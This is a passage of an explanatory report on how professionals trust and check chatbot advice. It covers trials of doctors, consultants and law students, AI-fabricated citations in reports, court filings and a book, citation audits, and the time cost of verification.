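The novelist Michael Crichton described a related habit, which he called the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect" after a conversation with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. People read a newspaper story on a subject they know and find it full of mistakes, then turn to the foreign news and believe it. Crichton argued that people soon discount everything said by someone who consistently lies or exaggerates, and that courts have the principle "false in one thing, false in everything", but that newspaper readers forget what they know.

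Nielsen's *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* extends the idea to chatbots. People are exasperated by the errors in one answer, then open a new chat and trust the next, even though the product carries a warning that it can make mistakes.

If the conjecture is right, experts would be poor judges of how far to trust chatbots outside their own field. But neither Crichton nor Nielsen offers any data, and their versions differ slightly. Crichton described trust returning when the subject changes, while Nielsen describes it returning when the conversation changes, so a person could show one pattern without the other.

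Forgetting is only one possible explanation. A physicist may remember that a chatbot was wrong about physics and still see nothing suspicious in its answer about tax law, because knowing physics doesn't help with spotting tax errors. The physicist may also use the tax answer without fully believing it, for lack of anything better.

It can also be reasonable for experts to place some trust in a chatbot outside their own field. A chatbot's reliability differs between subjects. For example, the share of dead links in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers varied by subject. An expert's question is also likely to be harder than a beginner's. A doctor who finds a chatbot's error about a rare drug interaction has learned little about whether it can explain how a mortgage works.

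The survey by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues described earlier indirectly supports part of the idea. Experts from outside psychology and biomedicine were not significantly more cautious than laypeople, so expertise in one subject apparently did not make people more careful readers of another. However, the survey compared different people, so it doesn't show that anyone lost trust in a source and then regained it.

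A direct test would ask specialists to rate a chatbot's answers in a field they don't know, either before or after they find its mistakes in their own. If finding the mistakes didn't change their ratings in the other field, Crichton's description would fit. The researchers would also have to check the answers in that other field, because continuing to trust the chatbot there is a mistake only if its answers are less reliable than the specialists think.

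## Does using AI make professionals' work more accurate?

Professionals who consult a chatbot usually still make the decision themselves, such as which drug to prescribe or which brand a client should invest in. In controlled trials, AI generally improved these decisions when its advice was mostly right. It made them worse when researchers planted errors in the advice or chose a task the model would get wrong.

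### Four outcomes of taking advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person who receives it can accept or reject it.

| | Professional accepts it | Professional rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Good use of the advice | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Good use of the professional's own judgment |

To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers need to know what the professional would have decided alone. A doctor who agrees with correct advice may have known the answer already.

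In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response and sources from CORA, a search-based system that the researchers had built on the open model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's responses to 82.6% afterward. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

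The published counts make it possible to separate the cases in which only the doctor or only CORA was right at first:

| Starting position | Decisions | Doctor finished right | Doctor finished wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 (under-reliance) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 (over-reliance) |

The doctors made the better choice about 64% of the time in both rows. But CORA was right much more often than it was wrong, so they lost 61 right answers through under-reliance and only 17 through over-reliance. The same counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time.

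The change in accuracy that advice produces is roughly

*a* × *A* − *b* × *B*

where *a* is the share of decisions in which the professional is wrong and the advice is right, and *A* is how often the professional then accepts it. *b* is the share in which the professional is right and the advice is wrong, and *B* is how often the professional accepts that. For these doctors, the formula gives 23.2% × 64.3% − 6.5% × 35.4%, or a gain of 12.6 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.8, because doctors also abandoned six right answers that CORA had agreed with.

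The formula shows why a tool that helps most people can make the best ones less accurate. Suppose a specialist would get 95% of these questions right alone, makes mistakes unrelated to CORA's, and accepts advice as readily as the doctors in the study did. The specialist would gain about 2.8 percentage points from good advice and lose about 4.2 from bad advice.

Citations seemed to make doctors more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice. When doctors thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice in 77% of cases, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when the advice was wrong and their own answer was right, they kept their answer in only eight of 23 cases if they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw none. The doctors rated the support themselves, so those already persuaded by an answer may have judged its sources generously.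 The study also had no group that reconsidered their answers without CORA, so a second look alone might have produced some of the overall gain.

### Doctors with GPT-5.4

Wu and colleagues ran a randomized trial in April 2026, using the 100 cases from their benchmark. They recruited 101 American doctors in general fields, mostly internal, family and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients, two under each of three conditions:

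- internet search and medical reference works, but no AI;
- the same task with a chat window to GPT-5.4, then the strongest model on the benchmark when asked for a concise but complete answer;
- any resource the doctor liked, including commercial AI tools.

The order varied, so practice or tiredness should not have favoured one condition. Software scored the 606 plans against the specialists' ratings of possible actions. The score, called F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of a plan's actions that were appropriate, with recall (*R*), the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included:

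F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An action whose omission or inclusion could cause severe harm counted 24 times as much as one with a mild effect.

Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The assisted doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone, but those systems also gave advice that could have caused severe harm.

This is partly because many doctors made little use of the AI. Transcripts of chats with GPT-5.4 came from only 72 of the 101 doctors, who sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Doctors who sent more messages did not score higher. Doctors who used AI outscored those who did not by more than the difference between conditions, but they had chosen to use it, so they may have been more skilled or had cases that suited it better.

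The transcripts also contained many appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. The doctors seem to have relied too little on the AI, although they may sometimes have had a good reason to leave a recommendation out or thought it too obvious to write down.

### Why a combined answer would have scored higher

Wu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the doctors had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans. The combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's advice in the same chats. This is possible because the doctors and the model missed different things. An invented case with ten equally important actions shows how it works, if five of the needed actions appear in both plans:

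| Plan | Needed actions included | Inappropriate actions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 6 of 10 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Model's | 7 of 10 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Combined | 8 of 10 | 2 | 0.80 |

The combined plan contains both inappropriate actions, but the extra needed actions outweigh them. Combining the plans would not have helped if the model had suggested only actions already in the doctor's plan, or many more inappropriate ones.

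No doctor in the trial produced these combined plans. Adding every suggestion would also add the wrong ones, which in a real clinic could expose a patient to an unnecessary drug. The calculation is better evidence that doctors discarded useful advice than that they should accept all of it.

The comparison with AI working alone may also be somewhat unfair to the doctors. The grader's strictness about implied actions probably lowers the scores of brief plans most, and busy doctors tend to write briefly, though the researchers had asked both doctors and models for complete plans. Eight language models drafted the list of possible actions, which doctors then reviewed and rated, so a sensible step that only a human would think of might have earned no credit.

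### How a second opinion changes a diagnosis

An earlier trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors a chatbot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes this 2024 trial, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without the chatbot. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

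Some of the same researchers then designed a more structured way of working. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both sets. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

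Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it as a second opinion, after giving their own answers, scored 82%. The comparison score without AI was 75%, from the second-opinion group's initial answers, so rethinking the case may explain part of that group's improvement. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the second opinion raised the score in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 83.

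The cases and scoring matched those of the 2024 trial, and the scores without AI were almost the same. This suggests that how a tool presents its advice matters, although different doctors took part and OpenAI may have updated the model.

The AI was much more likely to repeat the doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them first. The researchers checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the model had already seen the doctor's answer, but in only 3% when it had not. A professional who wants a second opinion should therefore probably ask the question before revealing a preferred answer. Otherwise, the model's agreement is weak evidence, and the model is less likely to suggest something the professional missed.

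### Advice with planted errors

These trials mostly used whatever advice the model happened to give. To study over-reliance directly, researchers in 2025 inserted errors into ChatGPT's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. (Automation bias is another name for over-reliance on a machine's recommendations.)

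Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the others got versions with deliberate errors in three cases. Doctors in both groups were free to ignore the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases |
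|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the groups' reasoning scores differed by an average of 14.0 points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

Every doctor in the trial could consult AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below it. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this is presumably an odds ratio, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

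The training did not prevent over-reliance in the Pakistani trial, which had no untrained group to show whether training reduced it. A more specific warning helped in a 2026 trial of similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw two cues. One was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and the other was a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it doesn't show which one worked, but the rating for each case could show doctors which advice most needed checking.

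### Consultants and a case GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known trial outside medicine, which involved 758 Boston Consulting Group employees. The trial took place in 2023, and the results first came out that year. The title refers to the uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. This boundary is hard to see because tasks on either side may look equally difficult to a person.

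About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, a project that the researchers had confirmed GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with GPT-4 finished more of the project's 18 tasks, worked faster and received quality scores about a third higher than those without it.

The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how a careful reader would interpret it. The researchers revised the task several times until GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when no person guided it. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

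| Group | Right brand | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives the average fall in correct answers as 19%. It was 19 percentage points, which is a relative fall of about 23%.)

The introduction to prompting seems to have reduced accuracy further, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The consultants who received the introduction also spent the least time on the task.

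The graders who scored coherence didn't know which brand was right. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 wrote arguments that scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it, after adjustment for other differences. A client would have received a wrong answer from a consultant, in writing that made it more plausible.

The researchers designed this single task so that one particular model would get it wrong. It shows that skilled people can follow a model to a wrong conclusion in their own field, but not how often such tasks come up. A current model might well notice the detail in the interviews.

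### Law students and legal research

Results in law have improved as the tools have changed. The first randomized trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and other colleagues later tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before answering, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They assigned upper-level law students to complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI. BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* (2025) gives the number of students as 127. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work.

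AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students' work contained hallucinations at roughly the same rate with Vincent AI as with no AI, whereas o1-preview introduced new hallucinations even as it deepened the analysis. A grade for overall quality can therefore rise while one kind of error becomes more common.

A trial at the University of Minnesota, published in April 2026, tested whether it matters when people use AI. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study, about 100 students worked on an unfamiliar property law question. Half used Gemini 2.5 Pro to combine five sources into a memo on the rule, and the others wrote it unaided. Everyone then took a closed-book test and wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts, both without AI. Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to revise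 the second memo with Gemini.

The students who used Gemini from the start wrote better first memos and finished sooner. They did no worse on the closed-book test of how well they understood the law, and they did better on the later task of applying it. This doesn't necessarily mean they had learned more, because students could consult their first memos during that task, and the Gemini group's were better.

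The rushed revision at the end often made the work slightly worse. Gemini also tended to narrow the gap between students, improving the weakest work but sometimes worsening the strongest. One would expect this if good students made fewer mistakes for the model to correct and had more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

Experienced professionals can draw on more knowledge when questioning a recommendation. The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

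| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half the images wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, which were simple categories rather than a chatbot's explanations, and made 30% of the later ones wrong. Accuracy may therefore differ considerably with a language model that gives reasons and is wrong less often.

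In a simulation using a language model's estimates of breast cancer risk, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also reports a strong protective effect of more advanced radiology training (odds ratio 0.09). The simulation involved only 20 trainee radiologists, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Other trials provide less evidence than they seem to. Everett and colleagues found no significant effect of years of experience, but the doctors in their trial received mostly sound advice and so rarely had reason to reject it. In the consulting trial, consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 points less likely to choose the right brand. That estimate covers consultants with and without GPT-4, so it may only mean that longer-serving consultants were better at such cases.

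Experience probably makes people better at rejecting wrong AI advice, but not reliable at it. Experienced people also have less to gain from right advice, because they already make fewer errors. They could therefore resist bad advice better than beginners and still benefit less from AI, or even become less accurate by using it. Experts' ability to spot errors also seems to weaken quickly outside their own speciality.

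### From trials to ordinary work

To count over-reliance, researchers must know which advice is wrong, so they use questions with agreed answers, such as the right brand in the consulting case or actions that several specialists have rated. To score a consultant's use of the Japanese smartphone figures, they would first have to decide what "adoption" meant. If the consultant accepted a model's unstated choice of market share as the measure, one judge might call it over-reliance and another a reasonable interpretation. The trials therefore provide little evidence about this kind of error.

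The sessions were also short, often about an hour, and no patients or clients were at stake. Professionals who use one tool for months may learn where it fails, or may gradually stop checking it. The Minnesota researchers warn that long-term use could weaken skills, even though a single session did not.

The models have changed too. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and even GPT-5.4 is older than the GPT-6 models of late 2026. If newer models are wrong less often, over-reliance will do less harm, and a larger share of the harm will come from ignoring correct advice. Professionals would still need a way to recognise the remaining wrong answers.

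Evidence from real patients is encouraging but less precise. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared ordinary clinic visits with and without the AI assistant AI Consult. Doctors who reviewed the records found 12.7% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). When language models reviewed the records instead, the estimated reduction was larger, at 21.5% for GPT-4.1 and 19.1% for o3.

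The reviewing doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with an agreement score of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with one another, so the larger estimates are not obviously wrong. But the estimates differ enough that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

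## What happens when these errors reach published work?

Researchers running a trial know which advice is wrong, but an error in a published report, court filing or book becomes known only if somebody finds it and makes it public. The best-documented cases involve references and quotations that do not exist.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

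Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen invented items credited to colleagues in the report and alerted the press, according to Accounting Times. DEWR (2025), a set of emails and letters the department released under freedom-of-information law, includes the questions a journalist sent on 22 August. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law.

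Another reference, cited in support of a point about modular design, gave a garbled title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the journalist, Carney's article argues against excessive conditions on welfare, so it would not have supported the point even with the correct title.

Deloitte first told the department that the errors were poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September the firm told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had approved AI for analysing computer code, but complained that nobody had told it AI was behind the errors. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Deloitte would pay a partial refund, and that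 the original report had also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

After a review overseen by its own Chief Risk Officer, Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary but stood by its findings and recommendations. PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes Rudge's reply that nobody can trust recommendations built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology".

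The invented footnotes alone don't settle this dispute, because they don't show that Deloitte misjudged the system. Deloitte said they came from preparing the text for publication. But if Deloitte could replace the references without changing any finding, the findings did not depend on them, and the original references misled any reader who took them as evidence.

### Court filings that cite nonexistent cases

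In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research on a personal injury claim and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers filed supposed copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the citations after the challenge.

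In 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began a database that mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total is not a count of lawyers' mistakes.

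Professionals do make these errors, however. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes an October 2026 judgment about the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. In April a senior prosecutor had decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. The written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 judgment called *R v J*.

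Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the prosecutor's decision six days later. The CPS disclosed the record of the decision on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers found that the case it cited, *R v J*, did not exist. The prosecutor said the reference should have been to *R v JTB*, a 2009 decision. The lawyers argued that the principles in the record did not appear in that case either.

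The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. Several of the principles attributed to the fictitious authority were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others. They did not say how the citation arose. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI summary in a web search, while the CPS said only that the error came from internet research.

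Being caught once doesn't always make a lawyer more careful. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite made-up cases again and then cited more in the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

### Invented quotations in a news story and a book

On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had posted an attack on an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. According to 404 Media, one of them had Shambaugh predicting that the boundary between human intent and machine output would "grow harder to trace". Shambaugh said on his blog that the quotations were false, and Ars Technica took the story down two days after publishing it.

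Ars Technica's editor apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called the error an isolated incident, according to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took responsibility. He had been ill with a fever and had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from the source material. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* attributes the invented quotations to ChatGPT. The site had dismissed Edwards by 3 March (Roush, 2026, *Ars Technica fires reporter for AI-fabricated quotes*). Searching the source blog for each quotation would have exposed the problem within minutes.

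Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on truth, came out on 12 May 2026 with a foreword by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. A week later The New York Times reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections it had reviewed. The Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of that report, explains how the newspaper checked them, which was to ask the people quoted:

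- The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words in the book.
- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said hers, but in a 2023 radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum cited.
- Lee McIntyre, a researcher in the philosophy of science, recognised the first half of one quotation but not the second, though McIntyre found the ideas "concordant with my work".
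- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett confirmed that two quotations were not in the book they supposedly came from, and added that they were wrong as science. One of them referred to "emotional and social signals", but Barrett's view is that signals are neither emotional nor social until the brain gives them a meaning.

Anyone with Barrett's book could have found that the quotations weren't in it, but only someone who knows the field could have spotted the scientific mistake. Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments using ChatGPT and Claude to help with the research, writing and editing. Rosenbaum accepted responsibility for the errors and promised to correct future editions.

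### Who found the errors

| Published or filed work | Who exposed the error | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report | A scholar in the same field | Knowing colleagues' publications |
| *Mata v. Avianca* filing | Opposing lawyers and the judge | Looking for the decisions |
| CPS record | The boy's lawyers | Looking for the decision |
| Ars Technica story | The person quoted | Knowing what was on the blog |
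| *The Future of Truth* | A newspaper | Asking the people quoted |

Most of these people had a personal or professional reason to check. Each could also prove the error conclusively, because the question was whether a book or sentence existed.

Subtler errors are harder to catch. Above the Law, a legal news site, described a 2024 court filing that quoted the US Supreme Court's *Bostock* decision as using the phrase "make a mockery of the law". The Court's word was "absurdity", and the AI had taken "mockery" from the other cases that *Bostock* cites. Because the case was real and the point was similar, a reader who looked it up might well have accepted the quotation.

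An unsuitable statistic can stay in published work even after public criticism. OpenAI's figure for the iPhone's share in Japan was still on the company's product page a year after Evans criticised it in detail. The figure was harder to disprove than the false claim that Crawford had written a particular book, because "market share" can mean several things.

### What a count of known cases can show

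The number of known cases depends on at least three things:

known cases = documents written with AI × share containing an error × share of those that somebody finds and makes public

The count can therefore rise even as models improve, because more people use them or check their output more closely. In law, use, scrutiny and model quality have probably all changed. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawyers also have more reason to check their opponents' citations. In October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

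Yet Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. If use and scrutiny both grew, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented material must have fallen faster than the count. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, and judges may have stopped remarking on minor examples.

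The fall may also hide a change in the kind of error. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to find than a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

The public record of exposed errors could badly mislead readers about which errors are most common. Suppose 100 reports each contain an invented reference, and 400 others each lack a vital qualifier. If readers expose 30% of the invented references and 1% of the missing qualifiers, the record will contain 30 invented references and four missing qualifiers. Invented references would seem to be the main problem, although missing qualifiers were four times as common.

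Errors in court filings are more likely than most to be caught, because an opponent has a reason to check them. A consultant's report or a market analysis usually has no opponent. Courts still miss some errors. Belanger (2025) reports in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that in 2025 a Georgia appeals court vacated an order in which a judge had sided with someone who had apparently relied on invented cases.

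*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucination with the roughly 40 million court cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the real number is almost certainly higher. Many of the 40 million also presumably involved no AI and little legal argument, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk in a brief that a lawyer drafts with a chatbot.

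Trackers can also count errors that AI may not have caused. In December 2026, Nebraska's highest court found two fictitious citations in a brief, but the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that one incident tracker still listed the case as an AI failure. By contrast, the barrister Matthew Lee warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that the 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases and do not establish how often different groups make errors.

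### Audits that did not wait for a scandal

Researchers can avoid some of this bias by checking a whole body of published work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two largest audits of scientific references, each covering about 2.5 million papers.

In the first, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. Each reference had a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for articles. They counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier did not match the citation and the title was missing from the main databases. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

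A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), measured how far the share of cited titles with no database match had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. It used this baseline because some genuine references never match a database. It estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. The rate was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds many social science and law papers.

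Both audits show that the problem is growing, but their estimates of its size differ. The *Lancet* figures imply that roughly 0.008% of the checked biomedical references in 2025 were fabricated, about a thirtieth of Yin's rate for PubMed Central. The *Lancet* audit's stricter definition probably explains much of the gap, since it would exclude an invented reference with no identifier. Neither audit can prove that a language model produced any particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate fraud.

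Audits can also be wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found. After a reader's question, İlter rechecked the result and withdrew it in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The software had garbled many of the references when reading them from PDF files. Using the papers' source files instead, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

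None of the references listed as phantoms in the first version were fabricated. Of the 13 references that were fabricated, nine were in papers from which the software had extracted no references. Nine of the 13 mixed real and invented details. One had the wrong authors and an altered title but the correct identifier, so anyone who followed the identifier would have reached a real paper.

Peer review doesn't catch all of these references, even when the reviewers specialize in the technology that produces them. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one nonexistent reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

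These audits don't depend on a scandal to expose errors, but they still count only what software can look up. To audit missing qualifiers, specialists would have to compare a random sample of published claims with their sources. They would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, because people dropped qualifiers long before they had chatbots. The count of hedging words in machine-learning abstracts described earlier did compare different periods, but a word count doesn't show whether a missing "may" should have been there.

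## When does checking an answer cost less than doing the work?

Searching for a book, a court decision or a quotation would have exposed most of the published errors above within minutes. Checking everything in a report takes far longer, and can use up the time the chatbot saved. Using a chatbot saves time only if

prompting + (number of claims × checking time per claim) + repairs < doing the work unaided

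Prompting includes waiting for the answer. Repairs depend on how many claims turn out to be wrong and how long each takes to fix.

Checking an AI draft can be compared fairly with writing by hand only if both produce equally sound work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The 28 minutes the second analyst gains over the first are not really a saving, because somebody will have to deal with the two wrong figures later.

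### A report with 40 figures

Suppose a chatbot writes a report with 40 figures, each with a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. With a 99.5% chance for each figure, that rises to about 82%. If errors shared a cause, such as one wrong definition for a whole column, more reports would be free of errors, but the rest would have more errors each.

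The table uses invented times to compare two people who receive the 98% report. The specialist knows which source to open and can check a figure in two minutes. The newcomer must first learn what the figure should measure and which sources are reliable, and by then has nearly done the work.

| Minutes | Specialist | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and waiting | 20 | 20 |
| Checking 40 figures | 40 × 2 = 80 | 40 × 12 = 480 |
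| Repairing 0.8 figures on average, at 10 minutes each | 8 | 8 |
| **Total with the chatbot** | **108** | **508** |
| **Finding the 40 figures unaided** | **40 × 8 = 320** | **40 × 12 = 480** |

Raising the model's accuracy from 98% to 99.5% would save the specialist only six minutes of fixing errors, while halving the checking time would save 40 minutes. As long as the specialist checks every figure, links to the exact page and table are more useful than a more accurate model.

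*GDPval* (2025), the paper on OpenAI's test of professional tasks, makes a similar calculation with real times. Experts reported needing 404 minutes per task on average, and grading a model's work took them 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts, but they preferred it to a human's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviewed every result and redid the unsatisfactory ones from scratch, the whole process was 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, it was slower.

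GPT-5.4, a newer model, matched or beat the professionals 83% of the time, which raises the formula's speedup to about 2.2 if the time estimates stay the same. As Lijo points out, even if a model's work were always acceptable, the speedup could not exceed about 3.6 unless review got faster. The formula assumes that people redo every rejected draft from scratch, which is pessimistic because many need only small repairs, but it also assumes that reviewers catch every error.

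People can also misjudge whether AI has saved them time. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced software developers took about 19% longer with AI, and their estimates of the effect were off by about 40 percentage points. Timing a few tasks with and without the tool is therefore more reliable than asking users whether it helps.

### Is a table with an unknown error useless?

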